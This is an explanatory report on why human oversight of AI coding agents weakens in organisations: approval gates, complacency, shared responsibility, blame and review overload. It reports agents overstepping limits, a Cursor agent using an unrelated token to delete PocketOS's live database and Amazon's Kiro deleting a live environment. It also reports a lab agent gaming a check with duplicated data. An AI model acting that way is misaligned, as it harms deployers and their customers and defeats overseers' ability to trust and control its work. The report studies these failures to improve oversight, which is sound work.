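# Why oversight of AI agents erodes in organisations: unclear ownership, too little training and early success

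## What oversight of an AI agent requires

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, code or accounts. Given the goal "fix the billing error", an agent reads the relevant files, plans changes, makes them and checks the result, whereas a chatbot only replies to a question. Deployers, the organisations that use agents rather than develop them, usually keep people in the process. Oversight is the work these people do to monitor an agent, judge its actions, and stop or correct it in time. The overseer is whoever the deployer expects to do that work, often the agent's user.

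Oversight can weaken while every formal part of it stays in place. The reviewer still has the title and the approval button, but looks at less of the agent's work, no longer understands it, or has no real power to refuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that engineers and psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. They argue that systems acting on their own across many steps call for new forms of oversight.

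Agents are now common in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their employers, and an organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one business function. Much of the activity is programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about a million individual actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, and software engineering accounted for nearly half. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers and gives extra weight to work with many small steps,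 such as coding. Even so, code is the easiest place to see how oversight works.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a subscription company keeps sending invoices to customers' old addresses after they change them. A developer describes the fault in a few sentences and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent searches the company's code, plans a fix, edits four files and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the shared code until someone accepts it. Automated tests then run the changed code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A second developer reads and approves the change, and the company releases it to customers. This is a human-agent pipeline, a work process in which agents do some steps and people assign, review, approve or correct them.

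An approval gate is a point where an agent's work cannot proceed until a person accepts it. GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code, has two such gates for its coding agent, Copilot. By default, a person must click a button before automated workflows, including tests, run on the agent's code. GitHub warns that without this step, unreviewed code could gain the power to alter the project or read its stored passwords. Later, if the project requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked for the work must approve it.

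Administrators can change both arrangements. Since March 2026, they have been able to let the workflows start without waiting for human approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the wait delays finding out whether the tests pass. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, added in September, that counts an AI reviewer's approval toward the number a project requires. The option is off by default, but if an administrator switches it on, a required approval can come from the AI reviewer instead of a person.

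People can oversee an agent before, during and after its run. Passi and Singh call these stages steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. Steering happens before the agent starts, when the developer writes the instructions, limits which folders the agent can open, sets a budget for computing time, or reviews and corrects the agent's plan. In real-time monitoring, someone watches the agent's steps and can stop it. In post-hoc auditing, someone checks the finished result and the record of how the agent produced it. In the invoice example, the second developer audits the new code before it affects any customer, so a mistake caught there only means redoing some work. An agent with direct access to the live billing system leaves no time for an audit before its changes affect customers.

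For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did oversight work at all three stages. Two of the four kinds of work the study identified, setting limits in advance and planning with the agent, come before the run. The developers had trouble reviewing code that agents had written, and some took the shortcut of treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this shortcut is.

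Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight of a single change from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, somebody studies results across many tasks and then retrains the system or reorganises the work. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A team leader is doing systemic oversight when they notice that the agent's billing changes keep needing repair and take the agent off billing code. Someone reviewing one pull request would be unlikely to see that pattern.

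### Approving each action, or watching with the power to interrupt

A person can oversee a running agent in two ways. Under per-action approval, usually called "human in the loop", the agent stops before each step, such as editing a file or running a command, and waits for the person to approve it. Under monitoring, usually called "human on the loop", the agent proceeds on its own and the person steps in when something looks wrong. The practical difference is that when the person does nothing, work stops under per-action approval but continues under monitoring.

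Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show people moving toward monitoring as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy and a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting weaken it somewhat. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions therefore catch errors while others reflect impatience, and the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed.

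In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in place of approval prompts for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check allows or blocks actions, and the product returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, which accounts for some of the gap. A plan also gives a person something to disagree with, which one command out of two hundred seldom does. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

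### Four conditions

Passi and Singh hold that any arrangement a deployer picks works only under four conditions. The overseer needs adequate knowledge of what the agent can do and where it fails. They must be able to observe and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output. They also need meaningful control over the work, such as the power to limit the agent's access to data or forbid a course of action. Finally, they must be able to intervene in time, by pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

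Intervention depends on the other requirements, because a reviewer who can pause the agent also has to know when to do so. Suppose the agent in the invoice example corrects the address on new invoices but still sends payment reminders to the old one. To prevent this mistake, the reviewer has to know that reminders run on separate code, see that the agent never opened that code, have the authority to refuse the change, and refuse it before release.

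In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and had neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Complete records do not solve this. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five cooperating agents of the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Auditing the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words of raw log.

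Passi and Singh's evidence comes largely from a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary laboratory tasks. The laboratory team turns parts of its own practice into repeatable tasks, runs the agents under conditions fixed in advance, and then reviews the outputs, logs and failures. Passi and Singh sat in on the team's discussions and took fieldnotes; those they quote date from October to December 2025. The setting is favourable for oversight, since finding the agents' errors is the team's job. The fieldwork shows in detail what finding errors involves, but not how often reviewers elsewhere miss them.

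One task used tracking data from videos of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies, which preserves the variation between individuals. An agent returned a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. It had taken one fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect duplicated that fly's values for the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed. Fieldnotes from a meeting with the lead researcher describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

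The margin of error served as the check here, as the automated tests did in the invoice pipeline, and the agent's shortcut passed. A developer who takes passed tests as proof would have accepted the work. The scientists caught the shortcut because they knew the rule the agent had broken and checked the record of its steps.

### Complacency and bias

An overseer who starts with all four conditions can still lose them. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that usually works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax and the remaining failures become harder to notice. This is related to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People often confuse two terms from automation research. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less because it has worked well. Automation bias is accepting a system's output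 over other evidence, including when the output is wrong.

Reviewers are complacent when they stop checking the evidence, as when someone who has approved forty good changes approves the next without opening the files. Automation bias affects how reviewers weigh the evidence they do see. A reviewer with this bias might open the files, notice that a customer's complaint contradicts the agent's summary, and still side with the summary. This can happen on the reviewer's first day, before any run of successes. Both kinds of approval look the same in the log, but the two problems may need different remedies. Clearer evidence on the screen could help a reviewer who weighs it badly, but it does little for one who has stopped looking.

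Organisations lose oversight in three main ways, and each removes one of the conditions. They lose control when an agent has no clear owner, meaning a named person or team who is answerable for its results and has the authority to change or stop it. A reviewer may spot the fault in the invoice change and still not know who can hold the release or withdraw the agent's access. Gaube and colleagues include explicit assignment in their definition of oversight. Someone who is assigned oversight without that authority is in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Reviewers lack knowledge when the deployer does not teach them where the agent fails. The reviewer then reads the four edited files, finds nothing wrong, and never thinks of the payment reminders. Observation is lost when people check less after a run of good results,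 because the records still exist but nobody reads them. Losing any one of these conditions can be enough to prevent timely intervention.

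## Who is responsible when an agent acts

In the invoice example, several people could each assume that someone else was responsible for the payment reminders. The developer who assigned the fix expected the review to catch mistakes. The reviewer saw that the tests had passed and assumed the developer had described the whole fault. The team that runs the billing system gave the agent access to the code but never looked at this change. They all followed the company's procedure, but none of them had the job of making sure customers' post went to the right address.

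Ownership can become unclear even inside a single team, because when people share responsibility for a check, each tends to do less of it. Agents also involve the outside companies that built the model, the software around it and the servers it acts on, and each company controls part of the result. After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it, even though that person may have had little say in how the system worked.

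### When people share a check

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to do less when they share a duty. Psychologists often study it in the laboratory as social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) lists conditions under which earlier studies found more loafing: nobody can judge the individual's contribution, the task seems unimportant, the partner performs well, or the members' contributions duplicate one another. Code review can meet several of these conditions at once. A second reviewer repeats work that the tests and the first reviewer have done, and the log records their approval but not how closely they read the change.

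A second reviewer can add little if each reviewer makes less effort because the other is there. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of faults. Two who work independently and with full effort would together miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if each catches a quarter fewer because of the other, each finds 60%, and together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. The company then pays two people to catch 84% of faults, when one careful reviewer would catch 80%. In practice the pair would probably do worse, since both are likely to miss the same difficult faults.

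In 2007, Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues in Berlin were studying what happens when two people monitor the same automated system. In Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), 46 participants did three tasks at once, modelled on the work of chemical plant operators, one of which was to monitor an automated process. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and their teams benefited from having a second person.

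People who review an agent's work usually do so one after another. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 by having two people check the quality of chemical products in turn. Cymek and colleagues recount that the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes. They then checked less often as time went on and missed more defects than people who worked alone. The partner's quality matters a good deal. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier research that found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner and found that a poor partner could even lead people to try harder.

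In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues replaced the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students uncovered a small area at a time with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they searched and for how long. One group thought it was working alone. The other received boards that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects, and had to find anything the robot had missed. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were left unmarked.

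People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area, roughly nine-tenths of each board, and took about the same time. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

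The result is suggestive but not firm. The reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07. The result may also have another explanation. By the last quarter, the people working alone had spent three blocks finding unmarked defects, while the robot's partners had not encountered any. The partners may have lacked practice, or they may have come to trust the marks, which would be automation complacency rather than loafing. In an earlier study that Cymek and colleagues describe, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot showed no loss of performance. Still, Cymek and colleagues' own setting closely resembles that of a developer who reviews code after an AI reviewer has commented on it, and the finding is a reason not to treat time spent as proof of a careful review.

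### Many companies, each with part of the control

A team leader can tell two reviewers which of them is answerable, but that is harder when the people involved work for different organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

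Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they themselves contributed, and rejected the common approaches of blaming the most senior official or the whole group. The most senior official often did not know about the decision or could not have changed it. Blaming the whole group lets each member off lightly and treats a clerk who objected the same as one who didn't. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when the person ought to have found out.

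An agent's action usually depends on at least five parties. A developer trains the model and may hire contractors to evaluate it. A tool vendor writes the model's standing instructions and connects it to files and commands. An infrastructure provider runs the servers and decides what each password or access key allows. The deployer chooses the tools and sets the rules for staff, and the user writes the request. Thompson's officials worked for one government, but these parties are often separate companies, so no manager above them all can assign a duty that none of them has taken on.

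Thompson's two excuses are also easy to make in this arrangement. The infrastructure provider may not know that an agent is sending a command, and the user may not know that an access key found on the computer could delete a database. Both may be telling the truth, but that doesn't settle whether either should have known, and contracts between the companies may not settle it either.

### Blame and the nearest human

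The anthropologist Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and explains it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish argues that the operator's blame is out of proportion to their control, which can be true even when the operator did make a mistake.

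One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Elish focuses on how readily the operators' error became the main story.

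Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered it. "Pilot error" correctly describes part of this, but it leaves out the designers and managers who had arranged for people to take over only when the automation could no longer fly the aircraft.

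Two accidents chosen to illustrate an idea cannot show how often blame falls this way, but they do make a practical test possible. After an incident, one can list what each party could have changed beforehand and compare that list with who was blamed. The test also applies to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, whose operator was later charged by prosecutors. Two incidents involving coding agents have enough of a public record to try the test on them.

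### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers used to run their businesses. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database also dates the deletion to 24 April.

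The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the live data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

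Railway replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the command and on the token's excessive powers, but disagree about why PocketOS had such a token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict one. Abdelwahab answered that tokens limited to a single workspace or project already existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since a narrower token would have confined the agent to fewer systems, but Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token limited to changing domains.

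| Party | What it could change beforehand | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model's developer | How the model was likely to behave when a task went wrong | It had no control over PocketOS's tokens or Railway's deletion rules |
| Cursor, the tool vendor | The agent's standing instructions and approval settings | A written rule against destructive commands did not block this one |
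| Railway, the infrastructure provider | What a token allowed, how deletion worked, where backups went | Deletion by program took effect at once |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Which files the agent could read, which tokens it kept there, whether it held recent copies elsewhere | It did not know that the domain token could delete data |
| The rental companies | Almost nothing | They depended on all the others |

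Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. Deletion commands sent by programs, as the agent's was, had no such delay, because Railway had built that interface for scripts whose developers had decided in advance what the script should do. Since the incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, though Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour that doesn't describe the actual cause. Crane argues, more usefully, that such rules are only advice to the model. A rule that must hold has to be enforced through the token's permissions or the hosting company's systems, where the agent cannot override it.

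Backups were a second point of dispute. Crane said Railway had stored them in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab said Railway also kept copies off-site and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

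Elish's pattern fits this case badly. The nearest human was the founder of the affected company, who had a large public audience and blamed Cursor and Railway. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility and said little about PocketOS's own choices, such as where it kept its tokens. Abdelwahab's title places the fault with the customer's AI. The rental companies had the least control and lost a Saturday's work. When responsibility is spread this widely, a party with a public audience can shift the blame to others, while the harm stays with those who had no part in the dispute.

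### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The incident interrupted one service for 13 hours. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* dates the Financial Times article to 19 February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

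Amazon acknowledged the disruption but disputed its cause and importance. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that gave the engineer more access than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon did not mention the reported deletion in its statement.

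The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. The December outage is therefore the better established of the two.

Several parties had some control over the deletion. The engineer could decide whether to let Kiro act. Whoever set up the role decided how much the engineer, and therefore the agent, could change. The Kiro team had designed the product to request authorisation by default before acting. Amazon's statements don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had arranged for Kiro not to ask. Managers could have required a second person's approval. Employees told the Financial Times that such changes normally needed one, but that nobody else had to approve this one. They said the company treated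 its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions.

"User error" is too narrow a description given that list. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with or without AI, and its own explanation supports a fault in access control. But the user did not necessarily create the role, and the phrase does not distinguish the person who held the permissions from whoever granted them and whoever should have noticed. Amazon's response addressed more than one engineer's mistake. It introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, both of which change how the organisation works.

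Peer review would have put a second person between the agent and the live system, which is a real improvement on no review. But it is another shared check, so it has the weakness that Cymek's experiments found. How much it helps depends on whether reviewers later learn what they personally let through.

Amazon's retail business had several outages in March 2026. One blocked checkout and account access for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

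This last explanation is itself a case of unclear ownership. Nobody updated the wiki page and a tool repeated it as current, yet in this account the engineer who acted on it is at fault. Reports also conflict on what Amazon changed. Fortune described an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Of the two measures, it has confirmed only the peer review rule from December.

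Managers also influenced how much engineers used these tools. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking this closely. The Decoder reported that Amazon later withdrew an internal ranking of Kiro use after some staff gave agents pointless tasks to raise their scores. The company told staff that heavy use would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway, according to Fortune. No public evidence connects the target to the December outage, but the target does show that people not mentioned in an incident report can influence whether engineers use an agent or do the work by hand.

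### Owners on paper and monitoring nobody does

Surveys more often cover who oversees AI across a whole company than who is answerable for a particular agent. In a 2025 edition of *The state of AI*, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said that the chief executive was responsible for overseeing its governance, and 17% named the board. On average, respondents said that two leaders shared the job. McKinsey, which sells advice on this subject, funded and ran the survey, and it collected the answers in mid-2024, before most companies had agents. A chief executive who oversees AI in general is unlikely to know which access tokens a coding agent can read. Even high figures for executive oversight would therefore not show that any particular agent has an owner.

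Hospitals provide a closer look at what happens below that level. They have used predictive models for years, for example to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, and such a model can become less accurate as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Someone has to keep checking it after installation. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed clinicians, computer scientists and policy specialists for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), and found that this work was often poorly defined and had no clear assignee. Institutions rewarded people for introducing new systems more than for maintaining old ones, so monitoring often depended on individuals who took it on themselves. (Other researchers use "responsibility vacuum" more narrowly, for a decision that nobody had both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand.)

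These were expert interviews, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of hospitals has the problem, and the models mostly made predictions rather than acting on their own. But the incentive the experts described is not specific to medicine. A team gets credit for launching an agent, while the person who reads its logs a year later has no visible result to point to unless something goes wrong.

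### What has to come with the name

Naming an owner for every agent may not be enough to keep people attentive. Cymek's 2018 experiment gives the idea some support, since people who expected feedback on their own performance stopped loafing. But they expected evidence of how well they had monitored, which a name in a register doesn't provide. In the circuit board study, people who worked with the robot already felt responsible and still found fewer defects, so feeling responsible did not make up for whatever had weakened their attention.

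Thompson's two excuses cover someone who could not have known about a danger or could not have acted on it. Such a person is hard to blame and is also a poor safeguard. An owner therefore needs information about the agent's permissions as well as its output. PocketOS owned the token that an agent used to delete its database, but did not know what the token could do. An inventory of each agent, its owner and every credential it can reach would have prompted the company to ask what the token allowed before the agent used it.

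An agent's owner needs authority over every system the agent can use. In the invoice example, a named owner who can reject the code but cannot withdraw the agent's access to the billing system has only some of the authority needed. If another company controls that access, the deployer must get the company's cooperation or keep the agent off the system. The AWS outage shows the opposite problem, because the engineer had broader permissions than anyone had intended and the agent inherited all of them. An agent should therefore have narrow permissions, even though its owner needs broad authority to stop it.

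No owner could have stopped a nine-second deletion by watching for it. The system has to be designed to leave time to intervene, through a delay before a deletion becomes final or a check before the command runs. Owners also need time for oversight in their working day, and a manager who becomes the named owner of thirty agents on top of a full-time job has little of it.

Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) describes an arrangement at one Amazon team that meets several of these requirements. An agent investigates alarms from the service behind Kiro, and a named engineer on call has the power to decide what to do. About 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can require checks before the rest. Early one Sunday morning, the agent delivered a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm, and the engineer replied with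 a single sentence. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has reason to present the arrangement favourably. Another weakness is that the engineer's understanding of the incident came from the agent. To check the diagnosis independently, the engineer would have had to repeat much of the search in the middle of the night while customers waited.

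## When agents produce more than people can review

An owner with full authority to stop an agent still needs time to understand its work. A company can run more agents in parallel, but that doesn't give a reviewer more hours in the day. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) models what happens to approval as the gap widens between what agents produce and what people can review.

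### Two rates

The model compares G, the number of decisions needing approval that agents generate in a given time, with H, the number a person can meaningfully verify in that time. Verifying a change means understanding what it does, its consequences and how risky it is, which takes more than seeing that the tests passed.

While G is at or below H, reviewers can examine every change and take responsibility for it. As G rises above H, they have less time for each change. Once G exceeds some multiple of H, which Romanchuk and Bondar write as τ (tau), reviewers no longer have enough time to understand a change, and approval becomes a formality.

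A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to trigger it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, even if they don't understand the decision. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand its inputs, effects and possible failures well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code and records, so even an expert can lack it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it. Ritual review is approval or rejection that no longer depends on what the reviewer understands.

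Unlike the unassigned monitoring in hospitals, Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum can arise even when everyone has a job and does it according to procedure. They limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, and it rests on five conditions:

- Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
- Each approval requires a formal human action, such as a recorded sign-off.
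- Nobody owns batches of decisions, so each one needs its own approval.
- Pressure within the organisation favours output over careful checking.
- The organisation assigns authority for each decision separately, not for a batch or a whole system.

Romanchuk and Bondar call the vacuum structural, meaning that better tools or training can delay but not prevent it. But most of the conditions they give for it are choices managers make. The conditions about batches and separate authority are nearly the same, and a company could change both by reorganising its approvals.

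### An illustrative example

Suppose one reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews and needs 30 minutes to verify a change properly. The reviewer can then verify 12 changes a day (H). If five agents each submit eight changes a day, the total is 40 (G). The reviewer can either spend nine minutes on each change or verify 12 properly and have no time for the other 28.

These numbers are invented, and six hours a day is a high estimate. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), and the median respondent reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. At 30 minutes per change, that is enough time to review two to four changes a day.

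The company could add reviewers. At 30 minutes each, the 40 changes that five agents make a day need 20 hours of review, which would keep four reviewers busy. Each further agent would add four hours of review a day. New reviewers would also have to learn the code before they could review a change properly in 30 minutes.

An organisation could have the reviewer verify a random sample of 12 of an agent's 40 changes. A fault in only one change has a 30% chance of being in the sample, but a fault repeated in five changes has about an 85% chance of appearing at least once. Sampling is therefore better at finding mistakes an agent repeats than at stopping a single bad change.

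Slowing the agents to a combined 12 changes a day would bring G back to H, but it would cut their output by 70%. The open-source project cURL reduced its incoming work more drastically in January 2026 by ending its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. A flood of AI-generated reports had used up reviewers' attention without producing useful findings. An updated version of *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes the case.

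Finally, the company could make one person answerable for the day's 40 changes as a single release. That person could spend six hours working out how the changes interact and how to reverse them. Romanchuk and Bondar regard this as a way to make responsibility personal again. But their own definition requires the owner to have capacity for the whole batch, and a batch can fail in every way that its parts can. Batch ownership works only if the owner can learn enough from the batch as a whole without understanding every change; otherwise, it only settles in advance who will be blamed.

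Romanchuk and Bondar's remaining option is to let automated systems release changes and hold the organisation liable for the results. They acknowledge that this leaves the responsibility vacuum in place for individual decisions.

### Is there a threshold?

Romanchuk and Bondar never measure τ and say they do not need to, because for any fixed H, G can grow until G/H exceeds τ. This shows that the ratio can pass any number, but not that review stops working at some particular number. They also assert that crossing the threshold is a "phase transition", an abrupt change of state rather than a gradual loss of quality.

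The example suggests that oversight declines gradually as agents produce more. Some changes take three minutes to verify and others take two hours, so a reviewer with nine minutes for each can still verify the short ones. A reviewer who fully examines 12 changes a day covers 30% of them when agents produce 40 and 15% when they produce 80. Review could still collapse abruptly if people gave up reading once they fell far enough behind, but showing that would require evidence about how they behave. Arithmetic alone supports the weaker claim that some changes go out without proper verification once G exceeds H.

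### Whether more tests mean less inspection

Companies often respond to a failure by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can reduce human inspection when reviewers are already overloaded. Each new test gives the reviewer another passing result, which takes seconds to read, while the code takes minutes, so a reviewer short of time relies on the results. As this becomes normal, people stop routinely opening the code and become less able to verify it, so H falls as well.

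More tests also help only with the cases somebody thought to include. In the invoice example, ten more tests of invoice addresses would all pass and still miss the payment reminders.

The evidence for this claim is indirect. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, some developers treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also skimmed and used the agent's plan as a substitute for its work. The study describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow fully. It did not compare teams with more and fewer tests, so it cannot show that adding tests made anyone read less.

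Automation might also improve inspection. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some developers they interviewed said that AI tools handled minor faults and left them free to think about larger ones. This benefit probably depends on what the company does with the time saved. If it sends the reviewer more changes, the benefit disappears. A fair test of Romanchuk and Bondar's claim would vary the number of automated checks while keeping the number of changes constant.

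Even if they are right about inspection, more tests could be worthwhile. A good test may catch faults that a hurried reviewer would miss, so the code could improve while fewer people understand it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm where output outran review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer within twelve months. The firm paid for AI coding tools without usage limits and gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

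He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. This accounts for stable differences between developers, such as some always having been more productive. But developers chose when to start, so other things that affected their output may have changed at the same time, and the comparison does not rule out all of these.

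The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The firm approached its target in the tenth month. In their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI and the rest to changes across the whole firm.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which probably made each change slower to verify.

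| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

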